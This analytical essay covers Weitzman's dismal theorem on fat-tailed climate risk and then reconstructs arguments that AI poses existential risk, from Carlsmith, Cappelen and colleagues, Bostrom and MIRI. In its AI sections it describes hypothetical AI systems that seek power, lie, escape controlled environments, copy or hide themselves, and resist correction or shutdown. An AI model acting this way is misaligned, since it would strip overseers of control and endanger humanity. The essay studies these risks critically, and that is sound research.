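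An invented example shows why. Suppose that η is 2, people do not discount the future, and future consumption will be the same as today's except for a 1% chance that it will be zero. The first guaranteed unit is infinitely valuable because it might go to people with nothing, but each further unit is worth less because those people would already have something. The best amount to set aside is about 13% of present consumption, or about 0.6% if the chance of ruin is one in a million. Both answers are sensible, even though the theorem's infinity is present in each case.

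Karp also rejected the claim that the risk of catastrophe makes the discount rate unimportant. *High Impact, Low Probability* (Dietz 2011) tested this claim by putting fat-tailed distributions into the PAGE model. Tail risks had a strong effect, but discounting could still matter. *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor* (Frank 2017) reproduces some of the results, which assume that people can lose at most 99% of their consumption. With greenhouse gases stabilised at 550 parts per million, the average social cost of carbon was $378 a tonne when Dietz discounted the future at 0.1% a year and set risk aversion at 1. It fell to $224 when he raised the discount rate to 1.5% and risk aversion to 3. The US government's estimate from the same model, using a higher discount rate and no fat tails, was about $43.

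Horowitz and Lange's argument works best if people can transfer consumption to the future with certainty. They noted that otherwise it matters how well an investment pays off in each possible future, including the worst ones. Millner thought such certainty was unrealistic for climate change, because carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that disaster remains possible under many policies. He built a model in which spending an amount *a* on cutting emissions changes only the odds of extreme warming.

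In Millner's model, the probability density of a very large warming *T* falls as *T*^(−*g*(*a*)). A higher *g*(*a*) means a thinner tail, and more spending can raise it but never lowers it. Consumption falls as *T*^(−γ), where γ (gamma) measures how steeply damage rises with temperature. The loss of utility then grows as *T*^(γ(η − 1)), and the expected loss is finite only if

*g*(*a*) > 1 + γ(η − 1)

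DICE uses a γ of 2. If emissions cuts keep carbon dioxide at twice its pre-industrial level, Roe and Baker's distribution for climate sensitivity gives a *g*(*a*) of about 2. With these values, the condition holds only if η is below 1.5. With a γ of 6.7, which Millner took from Weitzman's later work on damages, η would have to be below about 1.15. If the condition holds only above some level of spending, the best policy must spend at least that much. If it fails at every level, no policy short of giving up all present consumption is good enough, and the dismal theorem applies again.

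The fat-tailed curve refitted to the IPCC's newer, 2021 range has a *g*(*a*) of about 5.5. With η = 2, this easily meets the condition for DICE's damages, which is that *g*(*a*) exceed 3, but not the condition for the steeper damages, which is that it exceed 7.7. How people would fare on a much hotter planet therefore matters at least as much as how hot it might get.

A policy also has to affect the worst outcomes. Nordhaus noted that if nothing could prevent the very worst asteroid strikes, the loss from them would be the same under every policy, so however large that loss was, it would not help a government choose between policies.

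Nordhaus had also suggested that people could wait to learn how severe climate change would be and then change course. Weitzman agreed that this would make the problem far simpler if the damage could be reversed quickly, as it can with pollutants such as sulphur dioxide that soon leave the air. But about 35% of any carbon dioxide people add remains in the atmosphere a century later, and about 20% after a thousand years. In his 2011 reply, Weitzman calculated that if concentrations peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped permanently, they would still be around 500 a thousand years later, compared with 280 before the industrial revolution. People might therefore be able to do little about a coming disaster by the time they had clear evidence of it.

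### How bad is losing everything?

Weitzman's utility function makes zero consumption infinitely bad whenever η is 1 or more. Nordhaus imagined that people could spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might hit the Earth. Under this function, they should do so even if the chance of a collision were 10^(−1,000,000). He argued that societies tolerate tiny risks of catastrophe when removing them would be ruinously expensive, and proposed treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

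Millner thought that the other objections applied only to Weitzman's original set-up and that small changes to the model could answer them. He considered this one sound. His alternative is a utility function in which an extra unit of consumption is worth an amount proportional to

(ν + *c*/η)^(−η)

If ν (nu) is zero, this function is the same as Weitzman's. If ν is even slightly above zero, an extra unit of consumption has a finite value to people with nothing, and the infinity disappears. Using η = 4 and a very fat-tailed distribution, Millner found that the expected discount factor fell about 100-million-fold as ν rose from 0.001 to 1, and hardly changed above 1.

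Removing the infinity need not leave an enormous number, contrary to Weitzman's complaint. But when η is 4, a ν of 1 implies that an extra unit of consumption is worth only about 2.4 times as much to somebody with nothing as to somebody with today's average consumption, which many people would find far too low. With a ν of 0.001, the ratio is about 4 billion. The right value of ν can't be derived mathematically, so the choice depends on how bad people judge a catastrophe to be.

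In 2009, Weitzman had made a related reply. Nordhaus used the same type of utility function in all his own models, so if it could not be trusted in extreme cases, his results depended on a questionable choice too. This weakens the case for treating the usual models as a neutral starting point, though it does not show that a fat-tailed analysis is correct.

Surveys of what people would pay to avoid a catastrophe would not settle whether society's loss is finite either. Millner describes a population in which every individual regards zero consumption as only finitely bad, yet the total loss to society is infinite because a tiny minority are extremely averse to risk. A survey could easily miss that minority. It is also unclear how to get from the value of a single life to the value of a whole civilisation. Frank asks whether a civilisation's value is just the sum of the lives in it or something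 more.

Millner also found it absurd to model consumption falling to zero without anybody dying. Weitzman's approach in effect judges an outcome by the average welfare of the people alive in it, regardless of how many there are. Millner preferred to subtract a fixed threshold from average welfare and multiply the result by the number of people. This reduces the weight of catastrophes, partly because people who no longer exist do not count as suffering from low consumption. Climate science can't settle whether this is the right way to think about a catastrophe, because that is an ethical question.

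### Three conditions

The tail overwhelms everything else in a decision only if three conditions hold together. First, worse outcomes must always remain possible, and their probability must not fall too quickly. Second, the harm must keep growing without limit as outcomes get worse. Third, at least one available policy must be able to change the tail. If the possible harm is limited, or the tail thins quickly enough, rare disasters may still make up most of the expected loss, but that loss is finite and people can compare policies in the usual way.

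Weitzman accepted that Nordhaus was essentially right that several conditions had to hold at once, but they disagreed about who bore the burden of proof. Weitzman thought that economists who recommended gradual policies were assuming a thin tail, and that nobody knew enough about extreme warming to justify that assumption. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus concluded that there is no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies, so each risk has to be judged separately. In his 2010 draft, he had not yet found a clear case of strong tail dominance, but he thought other dangers, including asteroids, financial meltdowns and "robotic enslavement", deserved the same scrutiny.

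## Where do arguments about AI step from serious harm to existential catastrophe?

Weitzman's critics could test his theorem because he had written down most of its assumptions. Arguments that AI is an existential danger usually come as prose, so readers first have to find the premises. Four of the best-known arguments are clear enough to set out in numbered steps. Each contains a point where recoverable harm becomes irrecoverable.

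### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers whether AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would achieve. His argument has six premises. He gave each a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true, so multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all six are true.

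| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
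| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first four premises lead only to serious harm. Carlsmith compares a trillion dollars of damage to about six Hurricane Katrinas. That is not much more than the $770 billion he cites for Chernobyl, and far less than the $16 trillion that COVID-19 cost the United States by one estimate. The harm becomes existential at premise 5, where it reaches permanent disempowerment, and premise 6 adds the judgement that this is bad enough to count as existential.

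On these numbers, there is a 13.5% chance of serious harm and about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe. Even after power-seeking AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, humanity has a 62% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. This resembles the chance of recovery in Sienicki and Sienicki's identity, although a trillion dollars of damage is a much lower threshold than a civilisation-scale catastrophe.

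Carlsmith's 40% chance that a trillion dollars of damage leads to the loss of all human power depends on what would already have gone wrong. He expected "warning shots" first, in which people catch weaker systems lying or breaking out of controlled environments. If AI systems later do a trillion dollars of damage anyway, people have probably failed to respond well to those warnings. The 40% therefore applies only to a world already struggling to control its AI systems, and is little help in estimating what would follow an expensive accident in which no system was seeking power.

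Premise 5 also combines two claims, that AI systems would gain power over nearly everyone and that people could never get it back. Carlsmith did not give them separate probabilities, so his 40% estimate could reflect an 80% chance of takeover and a 50% chance that it would be permanent, or the reverse.

Carlsmith argued that the harm would be permanent. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but a power-seeking AI system might also work against the people trying to remove it, for example by copying itself onto an unknown number of computers. Carlsmith also considered whether people could share power with systems they couldn't remove. He doubted that this would be stable, because systems with long-term goals would still have reasons to gain more power.

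His argument does not assume fast capability growth. He thought serious risks could arise without it, though it would make things worse by leaving less time to learn from failures. The argument leaves goal stability mostly implicit. In one of his scenarios, a system behaves well for years after its release because an open bid for power is not yet worth the risk. Such a system would have to keep the same long-term goal throughout, but none of the six premises mentions this.

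Combining premises can easily hide the existential step. In an appendix, Carlsmith restated his argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is again about 5%, but the last premise goes straight from the existence of misaligned systems to an existential catastrophe. Recoverable harm is no longer a separate stage, so a reader cannot see how much of the argument depends on people failing to recover.

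In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without saying which premises had changed. If the chance of serious harm stayed at 13.5%, the chance of that harm leading to existential catastrophe would have to rise from 38% to 74% for the total to reach 10%. If the latter stayed at 38%, the chance of serious harm would have to rise to 26%. Carlsmith may therefore have come to think recovery less likely, serious harm more likely, or both.

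### Two premises and four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, use a much shorter argument:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

They describe four ways humanity might survive, which they call "survival stories". One premise is false in each story, and they argue that each story faces a serious difficulty.

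| Survival story | What happens | Premise that fails | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science proves too hard | 1 | Recent progress and heavy investment suggest otherwise |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | 1 | Developers are in a race, and all of them would have to stop |
| Alignment | The systems' goals give them no reason to destroy humanity | 2 | AI systems and people would compete for resources and control |
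| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | 2 | Safety measures would have to become ever more reliable as the systems became more powerful |

The step to existential catastrophe comes at premise 2, but it depends partly on how the terms are defined. Cappelen and colleagues define "extremely powerful" systems as those capable of threatening humanity's survival, so premise 1 already includes the ability to do existential harm. "Destroying humanity" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It does not cover AI systems that govern the world but leave people largely free in their personal lives, an outcome that Carlsmith's premise 5 could include.

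Cappelen and colleagues also note that readers who care more about catastrophes that kill millions can follow the same argument by substituting that outcome for existential risk. This shows how little the argument deals with recovery. All four stories are about preventing a disaster, and recovery comes in only indirectly, when an accident frightens people into banning the research. Small accidents are fairly likely but might not lead to a ban, whereas an accident that killed half of humanity probably would but is much less likely. Cappelen and colleagues accept that a stricter definition of doom makes it less probable. But the argument has no premise about what separates millions of deaths from the end of humanity, so readers have to account for the difference in their own estimates.

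Cappelen and colleagues look a few thousand years ahead, while Carlsmith looked about 50. If oversight had a hypothetical 0.1% chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure would be 5% over 50 years, 63% over 1,000 years and 95% over 3,000. Fast capability growth hardly matters over such a long period, because slow growth would produce dangerous systems too. But other dangers also look worse over a long horizon. In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues pointed out that nation-states pose serious risks of extinction-level catastrophes over thousands of years.

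The arguments also do not require any one system to keep its goals. Harmless systems would not stop people from building dangerous ones. If developers built AI systems that wanted only to do mathematics or explore space, the developers would soon go back to working on systems they could use.

The choice of format also affects the estimate. Cappelen and colleagues calculate the overall risk by estimating how likely each of four ways of surviving is to succeed if the earlier ones have failed. Dung objected in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that these four may not cover every future in which humanity survives. For instance, some futures with many superhuman AI systems do not fit any of them well. Leaving out ways to survive makes the risk look larger than it is. Carlsmith's format can make the risk look too small, because AI could cause an existential catastrophe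 without all six of his premises being true. He regarded his estimate as a lower bound.

### The argument from superintelligence

Carlsmith's argument updates an older one, which Bostrom made famous in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the reasoning from Bostrom's book and related work. In outline, it goes as follows:

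1. People cannot specify exactly what they want an AI system to do.
2. Whatever its final goal, the system is likely to adopt certain intermediate goals, including staying in operation, gaining resources, improving its own abilities and keeping its final goal unchanged.
3. By improving itself repeatedly, the system may quickly become far more intelligent than people.
4. When people notice that something is wrong and try to correct the system or shut it down, it resists.
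5. By then it can outwit them, so they cannot regain control.

Without step 3, the system does the wrong thing and resists correction. It could be dangerous, but people might still defeat it. The harm becomes existential at step 5, which depends on the rapid growth in step 3. Step 2 explicitly includes goal stability, because a system is less likely to achieve its goal if somebody replaces it. The claim that the harm would be irreversible rests on what a superintelligence could do, so anyone who doubts step 3 has much less reason to accept it.

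Swoboda and colleagues say that "existential risk" should mainly mean the risk of extinction, but this reconstruction ends with a loss of control. An argument for extinction would also have to explain why the system would kill people.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that people would lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, and Soares is its president. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that building superhuman AI soon, with anything like modern methods, would be a "death sentence".

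MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay that its staff wrote independently of the book and that Yudkowsky and Soares reviewed, sets out the same case in more detail:

1. AI progress will not stop at the human level and is likely to reach superintelligence quickly.
2. A superintelligence is very likely to pursue long-term goals persistently.
3. With anything like current methods, those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones.
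4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reason to wipe out humanity, and would be able to.

The step from serious harm to existential catastrophe is premise 4. MIRI gives several reasons why a superintelligence might kill people without hating them. It could take the air, water and sunlight that people need and use them for something else. It might kill people to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. Its rapidly growing industry might also produce enough heat and waste to make the Earth uninhabitable within months. MIRI compares a superintelligence's abilities to those of a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, but accepts that experiments would slow them down.

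Some economists' reasoning suggests a superintelligence would do better to keep people alive. Under the law of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything can gain from trading with someone weaker. MIRI replies that this no longer holds when the stronger party gains more by overpowering the weaker one than by trading with it, just as people stopped trading with horses after they invented cars.

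MIRI openly states the premises of goal stability and capability growth: a superintelligence would treat attempts to change its goals as obstacles, and AI systems could speed up their own improvement. MIRI needs no separate premise for irreversibility, since extinction is permanent. But it also assumes that people would not first learn enough from smaller disasters to prevent extinction, because many problems of controlling superintelligence do not appear in weaker systems and developers would have to solve them on the first critical try.

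Both versions depend on how strongly an AI system would seek power. Power is useful for many goals, but it does not follow that a system would seek enough of it to disempower everyone permanently. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish a claim strong enough to support the existential conclusion. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that substantial additional assumptions are needed to conclude that a system would resist being switched off in catastrophic ways.

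Even an AI system that seeks power might be harmless if it wanted the right things. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) identifies two further premises in the argument from power-seeking to catastrophe. One is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Carlsmith credits the philosopher David Chalmers with pointing out that intelligence and goals could still be strongly linked in practice.

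### How often do the premises go unstated?

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for hidden assumptions across a larger body of work. On 27 September 2024 they searched two databases of academic journals, Scopus and Web of Science, for articles that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction". They found 233 results, of which 188 remained after they removed duplicates, 110 after they read the abstracts and 81 after they read the full texts. At least two of the three authors read each article and used a shared coding sheet to record how it defined AI and risk, how it treated time and probability, and what it said about the economic and political conditions behind its predictions.

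They found that many papers defined AI by comparing it with humans, and that a considerable proportion brought in consciousness, sentience or autonomy. Attempts to calculate when disaster might happen, or how likely it was, were "very widespread". Almost none discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, data centres, investment and politics. Thorstad was an exception, having questioned in an earlier paper whether AI could keep improving rapidly, given physical limits and the falling productivity of research.

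This partly supports the claim that the premises behind the existential step often go unstated. Some papers in the sample were open about rapid growth, and one described an "inexorable" increase in intelligence, but they tended to leave out what that growth would require. Bareis and colleagues did not set out to study whether authors assumed that AI systems keep their goals or that the damage would be permanent, so their review provides little evidence about either assumption. The sample also included an earlier paper by Dung that does explicitly state a series of premises for permanent disempowerment.

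The review also gives no counts for "many" and "almost no", so readers can't tell whether "many" means 20 papers or 60. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases do not cover every publication and that critics of existential risk seem to publish elsewhere. Many people who argue that the risk is real also publish elsewhere. None of the four arguments above was eligible, because each appeared in a book or an unpublished report, or came out after the search.

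Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are more like speculative "wishful worries" than plausible outcomes that policymakers should prioritise. This conclusion goes beyond their evidence, because a paper that leaves out the supply of chips is incomplete, but its prediction could still be right.

Sceptics also have unstated premises. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks public arguments about AI risk into premises and labels each one explicit or implicit. The investor Marc Andreessen says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. His argument also assumes that it is extraordinary to claim AI could destroy humanity, a premise the paper labels implicit. Weitzman and Nordhaus similarly disagreed about who bore the burden of proof.

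### Would people have chances to step in?

Swoboda and colleagues examined three arguments that critics of existential risk often make in the media. One is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. They found little evidence of this, and even if it were true, the existential argument could still be right. Another is that AI is dangerous only because of human failings such as carelessness and malice, so people should concentrate on those. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every mistake in building or using AI counts as a human failing, then any technology is dangerous only because of human failings, and the claim is not informative about AI.

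The remaining argument challenges the existential step directly, by claiming that people would have many opportunities to stop a disaster:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. These include the decision to build it, the loss of human control over the resources it needs, the creation of a fully automated economy, its gaining access to weapons of mass destruction, and people's chance to shut it down.
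3. People have an opportunity to intervene at each checkpoint.

The conclusion is that people can prevent an existential catastrophe. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the simplest version of the argument when he said of a doomsday computer, "don't build one". Others have argued that a superintelligence would protect humanity because it would need people to supply its energy and chips.

Swoboda and colleagues found the checkpoints after the creation of superintelligence unconvincing. Such a system could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons facilities and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off. They thought it more promising to stop before building one. But developers might not recognise a dangerous system in time, and competitors would have to agree to stop. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause in training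 powerful models, and no leading AI company joined. That is only weak evidence about how companies would behave after a frightening accident.

Their reply is strongest if AI goes quickly from being controllable to being superintelligent. If its abilities grew gradually, people would first face systems that were good at some of these things and bad at others. Carlsmith stressed that "better than human" is far from "arbitrarily capable", and that hacking, raising money and building new technology would all meet resistance. He also noted that accidents had led countries such as the United States to cut back sharply on nuclear power. The case against the later checkpoints therefore relies on rapid capability growth to support the claim of irreversibility.

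However, slow growth would not guarantee that people used their opportunities to prevent a catastrophe. The checkpoints argument shows at most that they could. Carlsmith drew this warning from climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse more than 30 years later.

The table below shows how each of the four arguments treats the three premises. The row for Yudkowsky and Soares follows MIRI's essay.

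| Argument | Where the harm becomes existential | Goal stability | Capability growth | Irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Premise 5, with a value judgement in premise 6 | Mostly unstated | Advanced abilities stated, fast growth not assumed | Stated in premise 5, without its own probability |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Premise 2 | Hardly needed, because developers keep building new systems | Stated in premise 1, but speed matters little over thousands of years | Mostly left to the definition of destroying humanity |
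| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Step 5, which depends on step 3 | Stated as an intermediate goal | Stated as rapid self-improvement | Inferred from the system's superior abilities |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Premise 4 | Stated | Stated | Follows from extinction, with the lack of a second chance also stated |

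## Does uncertainty about AI produce a fat tail of its own?

In May 2023 the economist Chad Jones gave an online lecture on AI, growth and existential risk for Markus' Academy, a Princeton seminar series. The summary published by the series describes AI and climate change as "fat-tail risks". The remark appears under the introduction by the host, Markus Brunnermeier, and is supported only by a reference to Weitzman. Jones's own model includes a probability of extinction but no fat tail.

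The comparison works only if AI meets the three conditions that Weitzman's result turned out to need. For each condition, there is something about AI that might meet it.

| What the argument needs | Climate change | Candidate for AI |
|---|---|---|
| An unknown number that scales the outcome and has no clear upper limit | Climate sensitivity | Rate of capability growth |
| Harm that grows without limit | Consumption falling towards zero | Human extinction |
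| A policy that changes the worst cases | Cutting emissions | Safety work |

### A growth rate in place of climate sensitivity

The rate of capability growth affects how capable AI systems become after a given time, just as climate sensitivity affects how much the planet warms, and small differences in the growth rate compound. A measure of capability that doubles every year rises about a thousandfold in ten years, while one that doubles every six months rises about a millionfold.

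People also have little evidence about how advanced AI will behave, so in Weitzman's terms *n*, the number of relevant observations, is low. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), the uncertainty comes largely from incomplete knowledge, partly because there is little historical data, and laboratory tests cannot establish how a system will behave elsewhere. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that experts dispute both the structure of catastrophic scenarios and the values of their key parameters.

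The analogy between AI capability and climate sensitivity is weaker in other ways. Capability has no agreed unit, and developers partly choose how fast it grows, whereas nobody chooses climate sensitivity. Faster growth could also bring large benefits, while a more sensitive climate would bring few.

The tail also matters differently for AI, where it affects the chance of disaster but not its size. Suppose that growth in capability, on an invented scale, followed one of the two curves Weitzman compared for climate sensitivity, and that people would lose control permanently if it exceeded 10. The chance of disaster would be 1.4% with the fat tail and 7 in 10 million with the thin one, so the choice of curve determines whether the danger is negligible. But growth of 100 would be no worse than growth of 20, because humanity would have lost everything in either case.

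### Thresholds and very large losses

Harm short of extinction does vary in size, and a sudden change in how AI systems behave might give it a fat tail. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, explored this with a simple mathematical model. A system stays safe until a randomly varying quantity α passes a critical value α_c. It then jumps to a new state and causes a loss. Perrier leaves open what α measures, but suggests computing power or the intensity of attacks on a system's safeguards, among other things.

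Everything then depends on how the loss behaves just past the threshold. In an invented example, α is equally likely to fall anywhere within one unit of α_c on either side. Two possible formulas for the loss are:

loss = 1 / (α − α_c)

loss = α − α_c

With the upper formula, the loss grows without limit as α approaches the threshold. It has a 5% chance of exceeding 10, a 0.5% chance of exceeding 100 and a 0.05% chance of exceeding 1,000. This is a power law with a tail so fat that the average loss is infinite, even though α stays within a narrow range. With the lower formula, the loss can never exceed 1. It could have a fat tail only if α already had one.

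Perrier's theorem assumes that losses explode near the threshold, but in his worked example, larger losses occur further from it. The example is a "fold", a standard form from the mathematics of sudden change, and in his version the system's state grows with the square root of α's distance past the threshold. Perrier uses no data from AI systems, so his model identifies assumptions that would produce a fat tail but gives no evidence that real systems meet them.

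### One endpoint instead of a continuum

Extinction corresponds to the floor that Weitzman put under consumption, rather than to unlimited climate damage. That floor sets the largest possible loss, which is finite unless people value survival infinitely. If they do, any nonzero chance of extinction produces an infinite expected loss, with or without a fat tail.

The main difference between the two cases is that climate damage runs along a continuum, while an existential catastrophe is a single outcome with a probability. The shape of the distribution determines how much weight extreme climate damage carries, but someone who puts the probability of existential catastrophe at 5%, as Carlsmith originally did, needs no argument about tails to conclude that the danger deserves great attention. Weitzman's own example, a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe, didn't depend on one either.

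Structural uncertainty matters most to people whose preferred model implies a negligible risk. Suppose someone divides their confidence among three models of AI as follows.

| Model | Confidence in the model | Chance of existential catastrophe if it is right | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Intermediate | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Pessimistic | 10% | 50% | 5% |
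| All three | 100% | | 6.07% |

This person thinks the optimistic model is probably right, yet should put the overall risk at about 6%, sixty times what that model implies. (Computer simulations of AI risk show a similar gap between the mean and the median.) The pessimistic model accounts for 82% of the total risk. If better research cut the optimistic model's figure from 0.1% to zero, the total would fall only from 6.07% to 6%. But if this person cut their confidence in the pessimistic model from 10% to 1% and shifted the difference to the optimistic one, the total would fall to 1.6%.

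The argument therefore depends on how much confidence the pessimistic model deserves. Averaging the models does not determine this, and someone could get almost any answer by inventing a frightening model and giving it enough weight. But the averaged probability of catastrophe cannot grow without limit the way Weitzman's expected loss did. Even if the pessimistic model made catastrophe certain, 10% confidence in it could add no more than 10 percentage points.

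Evidence can also change the weights quickly if the models make different predictions about something people can observe. For example, a warning sign might have had a 90% chance of appearing by now under the pessimistic model, 50% under the intermediate one and 10% under the optimistic one. The overall risk would then rise from 6% to about 19% if the sign has appeared, and fall to about 1.4% if it hasn't. Models that agree about everything short of the catastrophe can't be tested this way.

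### When a reassuring argument may be wrong

Bostrom's point that a risk assessment may itself be mistaken is one reason to give some weight to a worse model. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this into a formula. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

where P(*X* | *A*) is the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. A safety report supplies only that number. In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if so, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

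A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Serious errors also occur when experts know the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium.

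Their main case was the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven, in New York, physicists calculated that the risk from one exotic form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year. The calculation had around 30 steps. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, there would be a 0.3% chance of at least one, far larger than the risk being estimated. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw. The argument had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. Yet their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument for safety does not mean that the danger is real, so the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails needs its own estimate.

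The same calculation applies to AI. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that puts the existential risk at one in a million. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 5% if it is, the total risk is about 0.25%, or 2,500 times the sceptic's figure. For colliders, several independent lines of evidence make such an error less likely. One is that cosmic rays have been producing similar collisions for billions of years. Nobody has comparable evidence about machines that outperform people at everything important.

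The correction has little effect on estimates that are already high. Suppose somebody puts the risk at 5% and there is a 10% chance that the reasoning is wrong. If the true risk in that case is anywhere from 0% to 10%, the total is between 4.5% and 5.5%. Ord and colleagues accept that uncertainty can lower an estimate as well as raise it. Uncertainty raises tiny estimates only because almost any alternative is higher.

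*What are the odds?* (Grossi 2025) shows how far ignorance can move a larger estimate up or down. It starts with the four ways of surviving that Cappelen and colleagues describe: a technical plateau, a ban, alignment and oversight. If each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance that humanity is destroyed is 6.25%. But some methods of oversight rely on aligned AI systems to watch the others, so those methods would be useless if alignment had failed. Allowing for this raises the figure to 9.4%. A ban on research is also a crude method of oversight, and allowing for its failure raises the figure to 10.4%. These increases apply only to people who overlooked the overlap when they chose 50%.

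There may also be ways of surviving that nobody has thought of, a possibility Grossi calls state-space uncertainty. Adding one unknown way with a 50% chance of working halves the original 6.25% to 3.1%. Adding four cuts the original figure to 0.39%. People who profess the same ignorance can therefore reach figures that differ by a factor of 27, and Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for assigning a number to the unknown possibilities.

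### Would safety work change the worst cases?

In Millner's climate model, spending more on cutting emissions could never make extreme warming more likely. Safety work on AI has no such guarantee. Grossi uses the term "option uncertainty" for not knowing what a choice will lead to, and his main example is a ban that fails. After a frightening accident, governments try to stop AI research, and funding disappears. Powerful AI arrives anyway, more slowly and mostly by improving itself, but by then people's methods of controlling it are out of date, so the attempted ban has made oversight less likely to work. Grossi suggests that something similar happened with nuclear power, where accidents led to cuts in research that might have produced safer reactors. His scenario shows that a ban could increase the risk, but not that it probably would.

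Even work that is certain to help may not reduce the risk in the worst cases. In the example with three models, suppose one programme halves the risk under the optimistic and intermediate models but achieves nothing under the pessimistic one. The total falls from 6.07% to about 5.5%. A different programme that only reduces the pessimistic model's risk from 50% to 40% lowers the total to about 5.1%, almost twice the improvement. Fixing common failures in today's systems could resemble the first programme if the worst cases involve problems that appear only in much more capable systems. Weitzman wanted economists to ask how much a bad tail can be thinned and at what cost, and the question applies to AI with little change.

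### Should anyone trust such numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw the opposite lesson from deep uncertainty. Forecasters can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events or to a well-tested theory. Astronomers can do both for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate how often large ones should occur. Human extinction caused by AI has no similar past events or well-tested theory to draw on, so Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimates of its probability to be guesses. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with strong track records.

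Track records do not solve this, because they are weak evidence of whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to establish reliably which was better. They also argue that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, which is a problem for the three-model example. Ord and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using outside evidence, such as retraction rates, to estimate how often arguments fail. But retraction rates are not evidence of how dangerous AI would be if a reassuring argument failed.

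Another criticism is that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines a die with three visible faces, one marked with a star and two blank. Judging by those faces, the chance of rolling a star is one in three. But only one of the six faces is known to have a star, and up to four could have one. Lohn calls the first proportion, one in six, belief and the second, four in six, plausibility. The gap between them measures ignorance. A 25% estimate of the risk from AI could come from somebody with strong evidence on both sides, or from somebody with a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%, who has almost no evidence either way. Policymakers would learn more by asking for both figures, although they would still have to decide what to do about the gap.

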